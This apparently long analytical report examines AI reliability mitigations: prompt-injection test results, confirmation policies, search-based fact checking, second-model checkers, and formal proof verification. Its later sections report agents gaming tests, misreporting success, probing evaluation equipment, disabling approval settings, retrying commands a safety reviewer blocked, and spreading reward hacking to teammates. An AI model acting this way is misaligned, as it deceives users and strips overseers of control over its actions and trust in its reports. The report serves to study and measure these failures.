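In either case, Astra did worse in Gray Swan's test than in OpenAI's own. Its 0.21% failure rate against GPT-Red would give an attacker only a 3.1% chance of success over 15 attempts. The improvement over Sol was also smaller in Gray Swan's test, where Astra's attack success rate over 15 attempts was about a third of Sol's. Astra's training against GPT-Red probably explains part of the difference. Sol's results differed even more between Gray Swan's test and an older one. OpenAI reports that Sol scored 100% on a collection of known injections through connected apps, but 15 attempts would be enough to break it in more than a quarter of Gray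 Swan's scenarios.

Gray Swan's figure for Astra may be too high or too low for ordinary use. The company chose the attacks, so they are presumably stronger than most malicious emails. But they came from competitions in early 2026, before OpenAI released either model, so attackers who could practise on Astra would probably do better. OpenAI also ran the test with safeguards switched on, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model itself.

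Automated attackers also missed weaknesses in dots. OpenAI sent them 50,000 simulated emails in 100 runs, including 16,600 attacks written by GPT-Red, none of which succeeded. In another test, GPT-Red revised its emails after seeing how the agent had responded, and all 2,638 attempts failed. Human testers then found problems in how dots handled sensitive information and in when the agents asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its rules and fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested, but it acknowledges that some known vulnerabilities remain. Exploiting most of these requires elaborate preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques.

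An attacker's 8.5% chance of success over 15 attempts seems far too high for an agent that reads strangers' emails and can make payments, but it may be tolerable for one that can only save drafts. The restrictions on an agent therefore matter as much as its robustness score.

### Asking first, or using a better model

Companies can also require an agent to ask its user before it does anything consequential. OpenAI gives its models a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions about when to stop and ask, for example before a purchase. OpenAI can change the policy quickly, without retraining the models.

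OpenAI tested this policy in simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software. The tests included no attacks on the agents, but the tasks had vague instructions, confusingly similar files and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI tested two generations of models with and without the policy, so the results allow a rare comparison between the effect of a mitigation and the effect of changing the model.

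| | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy prevented 57% of Sol's bad outcomes. Replacing Sol with Astra, without the policy, prevented 82% of them. Adding the policy to Astra made little further difference.

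If the policy had also prevented 57% of Astra's bad outcomes, the rate would have fallen to about 1.4%. It fell only to 3.0%, so the policy and the new model seem to prevent largely the same mistakes, plausibly because OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions. The policy also helped most with purchases, where it is obvious when to ask. A model that doesn't recognise a file as confidential is unlikely to ask before sharing it. Forecasters should therefore not assume that better models and better mitigations will each remove their full share of failures.

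These results don't show that changing the model is generally the better approach. The confirmation policy is a weak mitigation because it works only if the model follows it. A payment system that rejects any transfer without the user's approval would work even if the model didn't ask for confirmation. A business can write a confirmation policy in an afternoon, whereas it has to wait for the developer to train a better model. But every confirmation takes up the user's time, and users who get too many may approve them without reading.

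OpenAI has an alternative that interrupts the user less. In its coding product, a separate model reviews certain commands that would act outside a restricted environment and blocks those it considers unsafe. Sol tried to get around such a refusal in 5% of test runs, usually by resending nearly the same command, while Astra never tried.

Astra can still weaken these protections in other ways. In a simulation based on OpenAI employees' past work, a user asked it to set up a helper that would run every hour, fix failing software tests and merge the changes once they met the required conditions. Astra gave the helper every available permission on the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off the setting that required approval for each action. A company that depends on these approvals needs to keep the setting where the agent can't change it.

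## Experiments with retrieval, search and computing tools

Restricting an agent's permissions doesn't stop it from inventing answers to honest questions. The usual mitigation is to let the model look up or calculate answers, so that it relies less on what it learned in training. At best this removes nearly nine in ten errors, but on some kinds of question it has made no measurable difference.

### From a question to a cited answer

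A retrieval system typically gets from a question to an answer in five steps, and something different can go wrong at each.

1. The model writes a search query. It may leave out the detail that matters, repeat a false assumption from the user's question, or not search at all because it seems to know the answer.
2. A search engine looks for matching documents. The right one may be missing from the collection, behind a paywall, or in a format that the system can't open.
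3. The system ranks the results and keeps the best few. Ranking favours passages that resemble the question, and an overruled court decision may resemble it as closely as the decision that replaced it.
4. The model reads the passages. These are often short extracts, so it may miss an exception that appears two pages later, or it may simply misread.
5. The model writes the answer and attaches citations. It may add a detail from memory that none of the documents contains, or cite a real source for a claim which that source doesn't support.

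If each step goes right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five go right only 77% of the time.

The search tool can also fail, and a model may then answer as if the search had worked. In a test with a broken browsing tool, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the older model o3 responded deceptively 61% of the time and GPT-5-thinking 11%. Later models have continued to improve. In a similar test in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to fail to report that search was unavailable, according to OpenAI.

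Progress on such failures has not been steady, however. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes a test that asks questions about missing images. When the prompt also set a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 made up an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI explains that the model put the formatting instruction ahead of abstaining. Companies that connect a model to other software often demand a fixed format, so they should include a way for the model to report a failed lookup.

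### Calculating instead of remembering

A model that adds up a column of figures without a tool is predicting plausible digits. If it writes a short program and runs it, the computer does the sum as reliably as any other arithmetic, though the model still determines what is computed.

Suppose a passenger was injured on 1 March 2024, the time limit for suing is two years, and the airline spent 200 days in bankruptcy. A program can correctly add two years to get 1 March 2026, or two years and 200 days to get 17 September 2026. The correct deadline depends on whether bankruptcy pauses the limit, and the model has to determine that before it writes the program. If the model gets the law wrong, the program will return the wrong date even though its arithmetic is correct.

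Running code exposes some hallucinations. If a program calls a function that doesn't exist, it stops with an error message, which the model can use to correct the code. An invented package usually fails to install, unless an attacker has published malicious code under its name. But a program with the wrong formula runs normally, so nobody notices the error unless they know roughly what the answer should be.

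### A hard test of search

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests how much web search helps with difficult questions. It uses 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Many of the legal questions are bar-exam problems, and half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources.

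An automated judge then splits each answer into separate claims, searches the web for the cited sources, and reads them in full, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if its reference doesn't exist or has the wrong details, or if the source doesn't support it. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge marks a whole programming response as a hallucination if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. To save money, Fan and colleagues ran 100 questions from each of the other three subjects and checked five claims per response.

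Two of the models were tested both with and without search:

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
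| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Opus with search had the lowest average rate of the models tested. Both companies have since released much better models, so these rates are too high for current models. The differences between subjects will probably last longer.

Search halved Opus's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by 29%, but models did slightly worse with search in two of the eight comparisons: GPT-5.2 on legal cases and Opus on programming. Neither result is good evidence that search does harm. With about 1,500 legal claims and 600 programming responses per model, chance could easily produce differences of two or three percentage points. GPT-5.2's legal rate also varied without search, going from 28.8% to 33.5% to 25.7% as Fan and colleagues raised the model's reasoning effort from low to medium to high.

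The legal questions suggest why search might not help. In one, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse. A witness will testify that the mechanic mentioned plans, the night before the assault, to visit his mother in a city 1,000 miles away, and the model must decide whether the court may hear this. The relevant rule, an exception for statements of intention, is in any textbook on evidence, so it probably appears many times in the model's training data. But no document on the web applies the rule to this mechanic, so the model has to do that itself, with or without search.

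The programming results are harder to explain. Search halved GPT-5.2's rate, so it can help with code. Opus may have searched less often or for the wrong things, but this is a guess.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted bad references separately from unsupported content.

| Research questions | Bad reference | Content not supported | Either |
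|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |

Search eliminated most of the bad references. Subtracting the first column from the last gives the share of claims that cite a real, correctly identified source that doesn't support them. With search, these make up 22.6% of Opus's claims (about three quarters of its hallucinations) and 46.2% of GPT-5.2's (nearly nine tenths of its hallucinations). A program that only confirmed that each cited paper exists would therefore miss most of the remaining errors. It would have caught *Varghese*, but not a real case cited for something the court never held.

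Among claims with a sound reference, the share that the source did not support fell from 74% to 24% when Opus could search, but only from 66% to 49% when GPT-5.2 could.

Fan and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to document access. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results, although the judge could. A model may then have only a paper's title and abstract and have to guess what its experiments found. They also noticed that Claude cited encyclopedias more often and GPT cited research papers more often, which probably explains part of the gap. Opus's better score may partly reflect a preference for sources that are easy to read. That preference suits general questions but is less useful to a scientist who needs the original result.

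Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones, because the model generates each answer from the whole conversation, including its earlier mistakes. Hallucination rates tended to rise from turn to turn in the three subjects with citations, but fell in programming, where the follow-up questions became narrower.

The judge is fairly reliable. It agreed with two postgraduate annotators on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content judgements, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of content judgements. The annotators took about ten hours to check some 120 claims, or roughly five minutes a claim, which is longer than most chatbot users will spend checking each sentence of an answer.

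### Easier questions, with browsing on and off

OpenAI's tests from August 2025 used much easier questions. Two sets, both called LongFact, have questions that require detailed answers about broad concepts or about specific things such as people and places. A third, FActScore, requires biographies of notable people. The table gives the share of factual claims that were wrong, taken from OpenAI's separate charts for browsing off and browsing on.

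| Claims that were wrong | o3, no browsing | o3, browsing | GPT-5-thinking, no browsing | GPT-5-thinking, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Specific things | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

For both models, browsing removed about three quarters of the errors in biographies but only a quarter to a third of the errors about concepts. One would expect this if search mainly supplies missing facts, because biographies contain many rarely repeated details, like the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues studied. With browsing on, each model's error rate is nearly the same for all three kinds of question, which suggests that the remaining errors have little to do with how obscure the facts are.

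The better model and the search tool also seem to have prevented different mistakes. Replacing o3 with GPT-5-thinking cut the errors in biographies by a factor of 6.5, and giving o3 a browser cut them by a factor of 4.2. If these reductions multiplied, the error rate with both changes would be 0.9%, and OpenAI measured 1.0%. By contrast, OpenAI's confirmation policy for agents added little once Astra had replaced Sol. o3 graded the biographies, so it may have missed some of its own errors.

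Search helps most with questions that have one short, undisputed answer. On SimpleQA, a set of such questions, GPT-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% incorrectly without web access. Fan and colleagues report that it answers 95.1% correctly with web search. About 3% of the benchmark's own answers are thought to be wrong, so it can measure little further improvement.

The figures for later models are less complete. *GPT-5.2*'s safety report found error rates below 1% in five everyday subjects, including law and finance, with browsing on. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) cites a Mashable report that the model's hallucination rate was 10.9% without browsing. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* reports at least one major error in 5.8% of responses, apparently with browsing on. If the 10.9% is also a share of responses, as seems likely, browsing roughly halved the rate.

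In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, a faster model without extended reasoning. On questions about medicine, law and finance, it hallucinated 26.8% less than its predecessor when the models had web access and 19.7% less when they did not, according to VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8% as OpenAI shifts focus*. The larger gain with web access suggests that training can also teach a model to use search results better. OpenAI's September results on Astra's factual errors did not separate answers with search from answers without it.

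### When the document is already there

The four tests in Google DeepMind's FACTS suite, from December 2025, help show which step of retrieval is failing. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, 68.8%. It scored 76.4% when answering from memory, 83.8% when using the same search engine as every other model, 69.0% when its answers had to be based entirely on a long supplied document, and 46.1% on questions about images.

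Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* summarised this as the best models getting facts wrong about a third of the time. That figure is an average across four very different tests, and the image results raise it. The gap between 83.8% on the search test and 76.4% on the recall test doesn't measure the benefit of search, because the two tests ask different questions. Gemini 3 Pro's improvement over its predecessor is a fairer sign of progress. It made 55% fewer errors on the search test and 35% fewer on the recall test.

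The supplied-document test is the most informative here because it rules out errors in the query, search and ranking. The best overall model still failed nearly a third of the time. Some of those failures were answers that didn't properly address the request, so the share with unsupported statements was lower.

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval systems, has measured the same kind of error since 2023 by giving models a document and checking their answers for claims that the document doesn't support. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes an improved grader that compares new answers with human-labelled examples of hallucination. The leading models' scores on the original test had become so similar that Vectara replaced its documents with a more difficult set. Models apparently now have little trouble reading short, simple documents accurately, so most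 of the remaining errors come from long or technical ones.

### Legal tools sold as reliable

After the Avianca case, legal publishers could market their large, well-edited collections of case law as a safeguard, because a model that searches them should not need to invent a case. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these products with about 200 questions fixed in advance. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

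Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on 33% and answered 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on 17%, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete, so it gave nearly as many hallucinated answers as accurate ones. GPT-4 without search hallucinated on 43%.

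Retrieval therefore helped, but none of the products was reliable enough for a lawyer to use without checking. LexisNexis's slogan could still be literally true, since a citation can link to a real case while the answer gets the law wrong. For example, Lexis+ AI based its explanation of the constitutional test for abortion restrictions on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real case that had set the test for thirty years until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022.

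These tests date from 2024, and the products have changed since. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, compared three newer legal research tools and ChatGPT with lawyers who worked without AI. All four products scored higher overall than the lawyers. ChatGPT with web search was about as accurate as the specialist tools, but they were better at citing suitable authorities. The comparison didn't include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, so the results don't show how much their products have improved.

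### Why the measured gains differ so much

With search on, GPT-5.2-thinking made errors in fewer than 1% of cases on law in OpenAI's test, but in 35.6% of its legal claims in Fan and colleagues' test. Both figures could be accurate because the tests differ in almost every respect.

OpenAI used prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, where most people ask about things that many web pages explain. Fan and colleagues instead chose questions that search doesn't easily settle. In their separate set of 350 short questions, models often abstained when asked about invented papers and artworks, but tended to guess about real but obscure ones. A model that has seen traces of a subject may fail to look it up when it needs to.

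The definition of an error matters too. OpenAI's grader checked for false statements, while Fan and colleagues also counted true statements that the cited source didn't support. A casual user may not care about the difference, but a judge or a scientific reviewer would, because they rely on the source rather than the model.

Counting errors per response instead of per claim can also change a result by a large factor. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* points out that the rate per claim is far lower. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a report with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. AIgazine gives GPT-5.2's rates as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses with a major error.

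Even one company's figures for one model can be hard to compare. In August 2025 OpenAI found that 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims in ordinary ChatGPT conversations were wrong, and that 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. According to AIgazine, the December figures for the same model were 1.1% and 7.3%. OpenAI may have tested a later version, but an update alone is unlikely to have cut one rate by three quarters while raising the other by half, so the prompts or the grading had probably changed. The grader's accuracy is also uncertain. People agreed with it only 75% of the time in August, although OpenAI found that the grader was usually right when they disagreed.

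The most relevant test for a forecast is the one that most resembles the work being forecast. An assistant that answers customers' questions from a company's own help pages resembles OpenAI's easy cases. An agent that reviews the literature on a narrow scientific problem is closer to the research questions, where half of GPT-5.2's claims failed. Some of those failures should be easy to fix, because letting a model open PDFs is ordinary engineering. Fan and colleagues expect better reading and more computation to reduce unsupported claims of this kind. They are less hopeful about obscure facts, because people keep producing new ones.

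## Experiments with self-checking, second models and exact checkers

Search gives a model better material to work from, but some of the model's answers will still be wrong, and a checker has to catch them before anyone relies on them. How much a checker helps depends mostly on how often it accepts a wrong output. A model checking its own work is usually the weakest checker, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. A program that verifies every step of a formal proof accepts almost nothing false. Second models and test suites fall in between, though a test suite does much worse if the model tries to get around it.

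### Asking again and comparing the answers

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. A method called self-consistency collects several answers and returns the most common one. This raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on questions it usually gets wrong.

Taking the majority of many answers can be less accurate than taking a single answer if the model is usually wrong on some of the questions. Suppose 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions are easy and the model answers them correctly 85% of the time, but it answers the hard ones correctly only 40% of the time. A single answer is right 67% of the time overall, and the majority of five answers is right 71% of the time. With many more answers, accuracy falls towards 60%, because the majority is nearly always right on easy questions and nearly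 always wrong on hard ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) lists this among the known problems with majority voting. It adds that voting is inefficient when many different answers are possible, and hard to apply to an essay or a long program, where no two answers are the same.

Semantic entropy uses repeated answers to estimate whether the model knows the answer at all. A program first groups the answers by meaning, so that "1998" and "the court ruled in 1998" count as the same answer. A language model can do the grouping by judging whether each answer implies the other. If a share p<sub>c</sub> of the answers falls into group c, the semantic entropy is

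$$H=-\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

If a model is asked ten times when a court decided a minor case and gives the same year each time, the entropy of its answers is 0. If five answers are 1998, three are 2001 and two are 2004, the entropy is 1.03, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. A system can decline to answer, or run a search, whenever the entropy is above some limit.

Comparing several answers to the same question helps catch details that a model makes up afresh each time, such as Kalai's birthday, but not mistakes that it repeats every time. Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as one.

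### Asking a model to review its own work

A system can also show the model its answer and ask it to look for mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes performed worse after trying. A review can lower accuracy because it may also change right answers. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, a review that fixes a quarter of the wrong answers gains five, but those gains are lost if it also spoils one in 16 of the right answers.

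*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued the opposite, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot" in self-correction and tries to address it. Since then, developers have trained reasoning models to work through a problem at length, and these models often go back and correct a step before they answer. Self-correction has thus become largely a model-level fix, so the 2023 result is a poor guide to current models. Longer reasoning still doesn't reliably remove errors, as the results on Fan and colleagues' legal questions and on the pictures in *Humanity's First Exam* showed.

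A model may also detect a problem and leave it out of its report. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. In one session, an agent updating a set of tests mentioned in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test it couldn't convert, but its summary marked the conversion as complete. Better self-review wouldn't have helped this user, because the agent had already detected the problem.

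### How often two models make the same mistake

A second model can catch the first one's consistent mistakes only if it doesn't share them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another collection, in which most questions had ten options, they compared 349 models. When two of these were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

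Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often than others. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A second model from a different company can therefore still make the same mistakes as the first.

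Suppose a second model checks the first by answering each question itself and accepting the first model's answer if the two match. If it also misses half of the questions the first model missed, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, it accepts 30% of the first model's wrong answers. If it picked among the wrong options at random, it would accept 17%.

Kim and colleagues saw this problem when they used models as judges. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. They also underestimated stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong will reject the right answer. A company that uses an older, cheaper model to check a new one may therefore discard some of the new model's best work.

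Shared errors also matter when many organisations use AI for the same decision. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of job applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had picked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached similar conclusions with a different measure. It builds on a formula that removes the agreement one would expect by chance:

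$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement and c<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. In the simplest version, models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

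Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Similarity increased only slightly with question difficulty, which suggests that capable models don't agree only because the questions they still miss are the hardest.

All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even when the analysis adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same test (51% against 41%).

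Some of the shared "errors" are mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. When nearly all the models chose the same option, the cause was sometimes a flawed question.

Newer models still share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a vote can't identify which one. The comparison puts voting at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the weakest model's vote counted as much as the best one's. Even so, a company that had already found the best model for its work would have lost accuracy by adding the other 14.

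These studies all use multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to see whether two answers match. Two models writing a long report can differ in many more ways, so the figures don't directly apply to such work. Still, given these figures, one can't safely estimate a pair's error rate by multiplying the two models' individual error rates.

### Retrying until the tests pass

Programmers usually check code with unit tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Because the tests run the code, they avoid the misconceptions that a second model shares with the first, but they check only the cases somebody thought of.

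Stroebl and colleagues had models write at least 200 solutions to each task in HumanEval, a collection of small programming problems. They then ran the solutions that passed the original tests on a much larger hidden set of tests. Weaker models' accepted solutions failed the hidden tests more often than stronger models' did.

A weak model that retries until its code passes the tests therefore cannot be more accurate than the share of its passing solutions that are correct. For many of the models, this limit was below the first-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading model, so they could not have caught up by retrying, however much computing power they used.

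Retrying can also do more harm than good. If a hidden bug does four times as much harm as working code does good, accepting a solution is worthwhile on average only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers follows the same reasoning. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a passing solution to a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. Even when Stroebl and colleagues treated computation as free, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For some combinations of weak models and harmful bugs it was zero, meaning the company would do better not to use the model.

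The models in this experiment are old, and a current model would solve most of these problems on the first attempt. But the limit follows mathematically from using an imperfect checker, so it applies to any model on tasks hard enough to need many attempts. Raising the limit requires a better model or better tests.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Unit tests become much less reliable when an agent looks for a way to pass them without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, an agent might rewrite the test file, or write a program that recognises the test's input and prints the expected output. As with attackers, a test suite's record of catching ordinary mistakes is weak evidence of how many such cheats will get past it.

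Cheating can make up a large share of apparent successes. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges that required finding a hidden piece of text, and audited every run. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the web for published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing equipment.

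Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more after being warned. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the testing equipment, so blocking the web wouldn't have stopped it.

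*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. According to CyberScoop, the institute found no link between a model's capability and how much it cheated, and attributed differences in cheating to training. Models often failed to acknowledge that they had cheated, and fewer than half said the cheating was wrong when a user challenged them. Asking an agent whether it cheated is therefore a poor substitute for inspecting what it did.

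In December 2026, Gray Swan published the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's more recent Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

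Some of this cheating doesn't involve tests. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A check that measured only free space would have accepted the result.

The cheating rate depends heavily on the model. But even at Astra's rate, an agent that did 100 such tasks would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once, if the runs were independent.

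### Agents that learn to cheat from each other

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code, which is another way their errors can become correlated. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

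When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see a record of their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even without seeing anyone else cheat, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was left out.

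Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. One explanation is that the record showed them code that passed a test honest code couldn't pass. Agents may therefore learn to cheat from rejected work if the system keeps it where they can read it.

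Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 after one warning about the faulty test and to 2 after a second. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Cheating could also carry over to new problems. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, which suggests that starting new conversations often is an easy precaution.

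The results depend on the model and the problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem spread from 11% to 30% of agents in three rounds, but no agents cheated on a second problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the 94% is not an estimate of how often real teams cheat. It does show that tests of single agents can badly underestimate what a team will do.

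### Proofs that a computer checks step by step

In mathematics, a checker can be nearly exact. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians usually do this checking with software such as Lean, a language introduced in 2013 (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones. If a model invents a theorem or skips a step, the kernel rejects the proof.

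As Stroebl and colleagues point out, a checker that never accepts a wrong answer can safely be used with any number of attempts. If it wrongly rejects some correct answers, the model can try again. A model that hallucinates most of the time can therefore still produce a correct proof, as long as it succeeds occasionally and somebody pays for the failed attempts.

The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day.

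People didn't have to check the steps, but they did have to confirm that Lean had proved the intended statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, shows how easily a statement can go wrong. It gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for natural numbers a, b and c, and any n of at least 3,

$$a^n+b^n\neq c^n$$

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. At least nobody could prove it. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

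For the Riemann hypothesis this risk was small. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before there was a proof. That statement is part of Mathlib, a library that experts vet, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly.

Other statements are much harder to check. The Xena blog describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but readers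 could easily have assumed so because the paper came with Lean code.

The checking software can also have bugs. Xena mentions a recent one in Lean that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs. For the Riemann proof, the community therefore ran several checkers written independently in different programming languages. Two of them have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is consistent, which guards against shared mistakes like those in Knight and Leveson's programs.

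Outside mathematicians repeated the work. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, searched the source files for anything that might introduce an unproved assumption and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, which rules out hidden changes to the definitions.

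Such precautions matter when an AI system writes the proof. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that got false proofs past a grading program built around Lean. The flaw was in the grader's own checks, so a company that relies on Lean has to secure the software around it too.

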